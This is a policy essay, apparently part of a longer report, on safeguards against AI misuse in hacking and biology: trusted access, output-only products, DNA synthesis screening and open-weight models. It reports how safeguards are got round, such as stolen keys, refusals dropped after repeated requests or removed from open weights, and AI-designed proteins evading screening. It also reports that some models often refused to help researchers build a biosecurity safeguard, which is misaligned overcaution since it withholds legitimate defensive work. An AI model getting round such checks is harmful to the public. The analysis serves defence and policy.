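Hardware keys, address allowlists and short-lived credentials make a trusted account harder to steal. A short-lived credential is a login token that expires after a short time, such as an hour. With hourly tokens, the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have needed up to 500 of them. But an hour is long enough to ask for one exploit, and a thief who controls the computer that renews the tokens can take each new one. None of these measures affects an insider, who is allowed to use the key, the token and the address.

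Blocks that stay in place at every access tier also apply to insiders. For example, a dishonest security tester in Anthropic's program still faces the ban on extortion and the biology safeguards. Such blocks do little to hinder honest customers when they cover things no honest customer needs. They can't cover ordinary exploits, because many customers apply for access to those.

Another design gives customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Claude Security, its product for scanning code with Mythos 5, returns only findings. Each flaw comes with a standard category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. Customers who want to work on a fix with an AI model use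 the models they already had, so the scan doesn't extend their access to Mythos.

Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to run Mythos inside their own products. A hospital that buys one of these products might receive a patch or an alert without being able to send the model a request. This makes vetting mistakes less harmful, because a criminal who buys the product under a false name can't ask the model for ransomware, even if the model's safeguards are loose.

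The results can still help an attacker, because they list unfixed flaws. Much commercial software contains open-source parts that other organisations also use, so some of the flaws may exist in their systems too. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but a criminal could upload a copy of somebody else's.

Even a patch shows which lines of code were wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on this problem on its page *Open-weight models*. The group gave GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A customer of an output-only product could try the same with the patches it returns. These products remove the easiest form of misuse, but the developer still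 has reason to check who the customer is and whose code they are scanning.

### Gene synthesis, where suppliers check the order and the customer

Companies that make DNA to order have combined both kinds of safeguard for years. In sequence screening, software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, much as a content classifier compares a request with a list of prohibited subjects. In customer screening, the supplier checks who is buying and why. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how suppliers began screening voluntarily after scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

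Suppliers also faced customers who tried one firm after another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that members of an industry consortium adopted a common protocol partly to prevent this. By 2024, the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

How closely a nucleic acid supplier checks a customer depends on what the customer orders. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent guidance and finds agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. They need to establish that the customer has a legitimate purpose only if the order contains a sequence of concern, one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent. This resembles Wybitul's proposal to ask for credentials when a conversation reaches a sensitive subject.

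Under this arrangement, a harmful order goes out if the sequence screening misses it or if the customer talks their way through the follow-up check, so the error rates roughly add instead of multiplying. With the earlier error rates of 5% and 20%, the total is 5% + (95% × 20%) = 24%, less whatever the basic identity check prevents. A supplier that refused every flagged order and checked every customer could reduce this to 1%, but vaccine laboratories could then never buy the sequences they need. If the supplier wants to serve them, the follow-up check has to be very accurate. Lowering its error rate to 2% would bring the total down to about 7%.

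Good customer checks are expensive. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite estimates that following up a flagged order costs a supplier £73 for the customer check and £0.53 for the sequence check. They tested whether AI could do the routine part, such as confirming that a customer works at the institution they name and searching sanctions lists. On 41 customer profiles, the best system was right about as often as two human experts (90.2% and 89.0% of the time). Using AI cut the cost per customer, including a final human decision, from $14.04 to $1.18.

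Acelas and colleagues left several OpenAI and Anthropic models out of their work on a safeguard against biological attacks because the models often refused to help, citing biosecurity concerns.

Tests of the screening have found serious gaps. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers disguised orders for genetic material related to a regulated virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide it. The industry consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT, and said its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as an unknown buyer's success rate, but it is less reassuring about a dishonest employee of a respected laboratory, who would benefit from the same reputation.

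In 2025, a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The team then helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. As with jailbreaks, suppliers can repair a weakness quickly, but only after someone has looked for and found it.

The US government now plans to look for such weaknesses regularly. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes a policy issued on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the federal standards agency, will write the screening standards and test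 the suppliers' systems by attacking them. An institution can lose funding over one researcher's violation, so it has a reason to watch its staff.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that serves only those buyers can still skip the checks and charge less. But the independent tests would produce evidence on error rates, which is missing for OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetting programs.

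### Models anyone can download

Once a model's weights are published, the developer has no account to close, and users can train away the model's refusals, though they often don't need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two models tested, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

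Gene synthesis has a similar problem with benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these machines can bypass the supplier's checks on the sequence and the customer. The new federal policy therefore requires them to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Manufacturers can build that requirement into a machine, but published model weights are only a file, and anyone who has it can remove the developer's checks.

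The remaining protection is that downloadable models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they are only months behind. In July tests, AISI found that the leading downloadable models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap in October for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

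The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to sell without cyber safeguards and gave it to a small group of defenders in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has stronger models now, but anyone with enough computing power can run a model that performs about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests.

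An attacker who will settle for older capabilities can therefore avoid all of a closed developer's safeguards by using an open model. In the earlier example, 2.58% of attempts to get help succeeded. If 30% of attackers are content with an open model, about 32% of all attempts succeed, and perfect safeguards on the closed models would only lower that to 30%. Open models are also often cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

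Safeguards on closed models still restrict access to the most recent months of progress, which open models have not yet matched. AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders, but five months is much less useful to them if they can't use the restricted model to find and fix flaws. This strengthens the case for trusted-access programs in cybersecurity, even though these programs make some misuse easier.

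The period also has to be long enough for defenders to fix flaws. When Z.ai learned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time, and users can remove any safeguards added during the delay.

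AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. In biology, an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, so an open model as good as last spring's closed ones may add less to the danger. Many people who use open models rent them from a hosting company, which can monitor and close their accounts. But users can choose a host that doesn't monitor them, or buy hardware to run the model themselves. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within about a year.

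### Where to put the effort

Wybitul and OpenAI put much of the emphasis on access controls, because the text of a dual-use request doesn't show who sent it. Downloadable models make it more urgent to give defenders access, because attackers get the same abilities a few months later, and defenders who are blocked today will be less prepared. But a trusted account can be used by someone who shouldn't have it, so the case for relying on access controls is strongest for programs with few users, strong sign-in protection and close monitoring.

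The main argument for stronger content safeguards is that vetting can't stop some attackers, such as thieves with stolen accounts. Classifiers also now take little compute to run, and better safeguards have made jailbreaks slower to find. These arguments are strongest for requests that hardly anyone has a good reason to make. For exploit requests, a stricter classifier mostly sends honest testers to the trusted-access program, along with any attackers who can get into it.

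Of these approaches, only leaving dangerous knowledge out of training can still work after the weights are released, although later fine-tuning may undo it. Wybitul objects that it also withholds the knowledge from vaccine researchers. A model that can search the web may still find some of the missing facts. The method suits a few areas of biology much better than it suits hacking, because a model that writes and debugs code well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

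Some people would rather release capable models and strengthen defences. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's argument is more convincing for hospitals, since a free model doesn't help an organisation that has nobody to run it, but Delangue's is stronger for defenders whom OpenAI and Anthropic have turned away.

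Several AI companies also want more safeguards that don't depend on any model. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws requiring DNA orders to be screened, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced. The companies would bear little of the cost, but the proposal is sound because a DNA supplier can stop a customer whichever model helped plan the order.

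Hacking has no equivalent supplier, so the last check is the target's own security. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that existing good practice could prevent nearly all of those attacks. It also found the current attack tools easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier.
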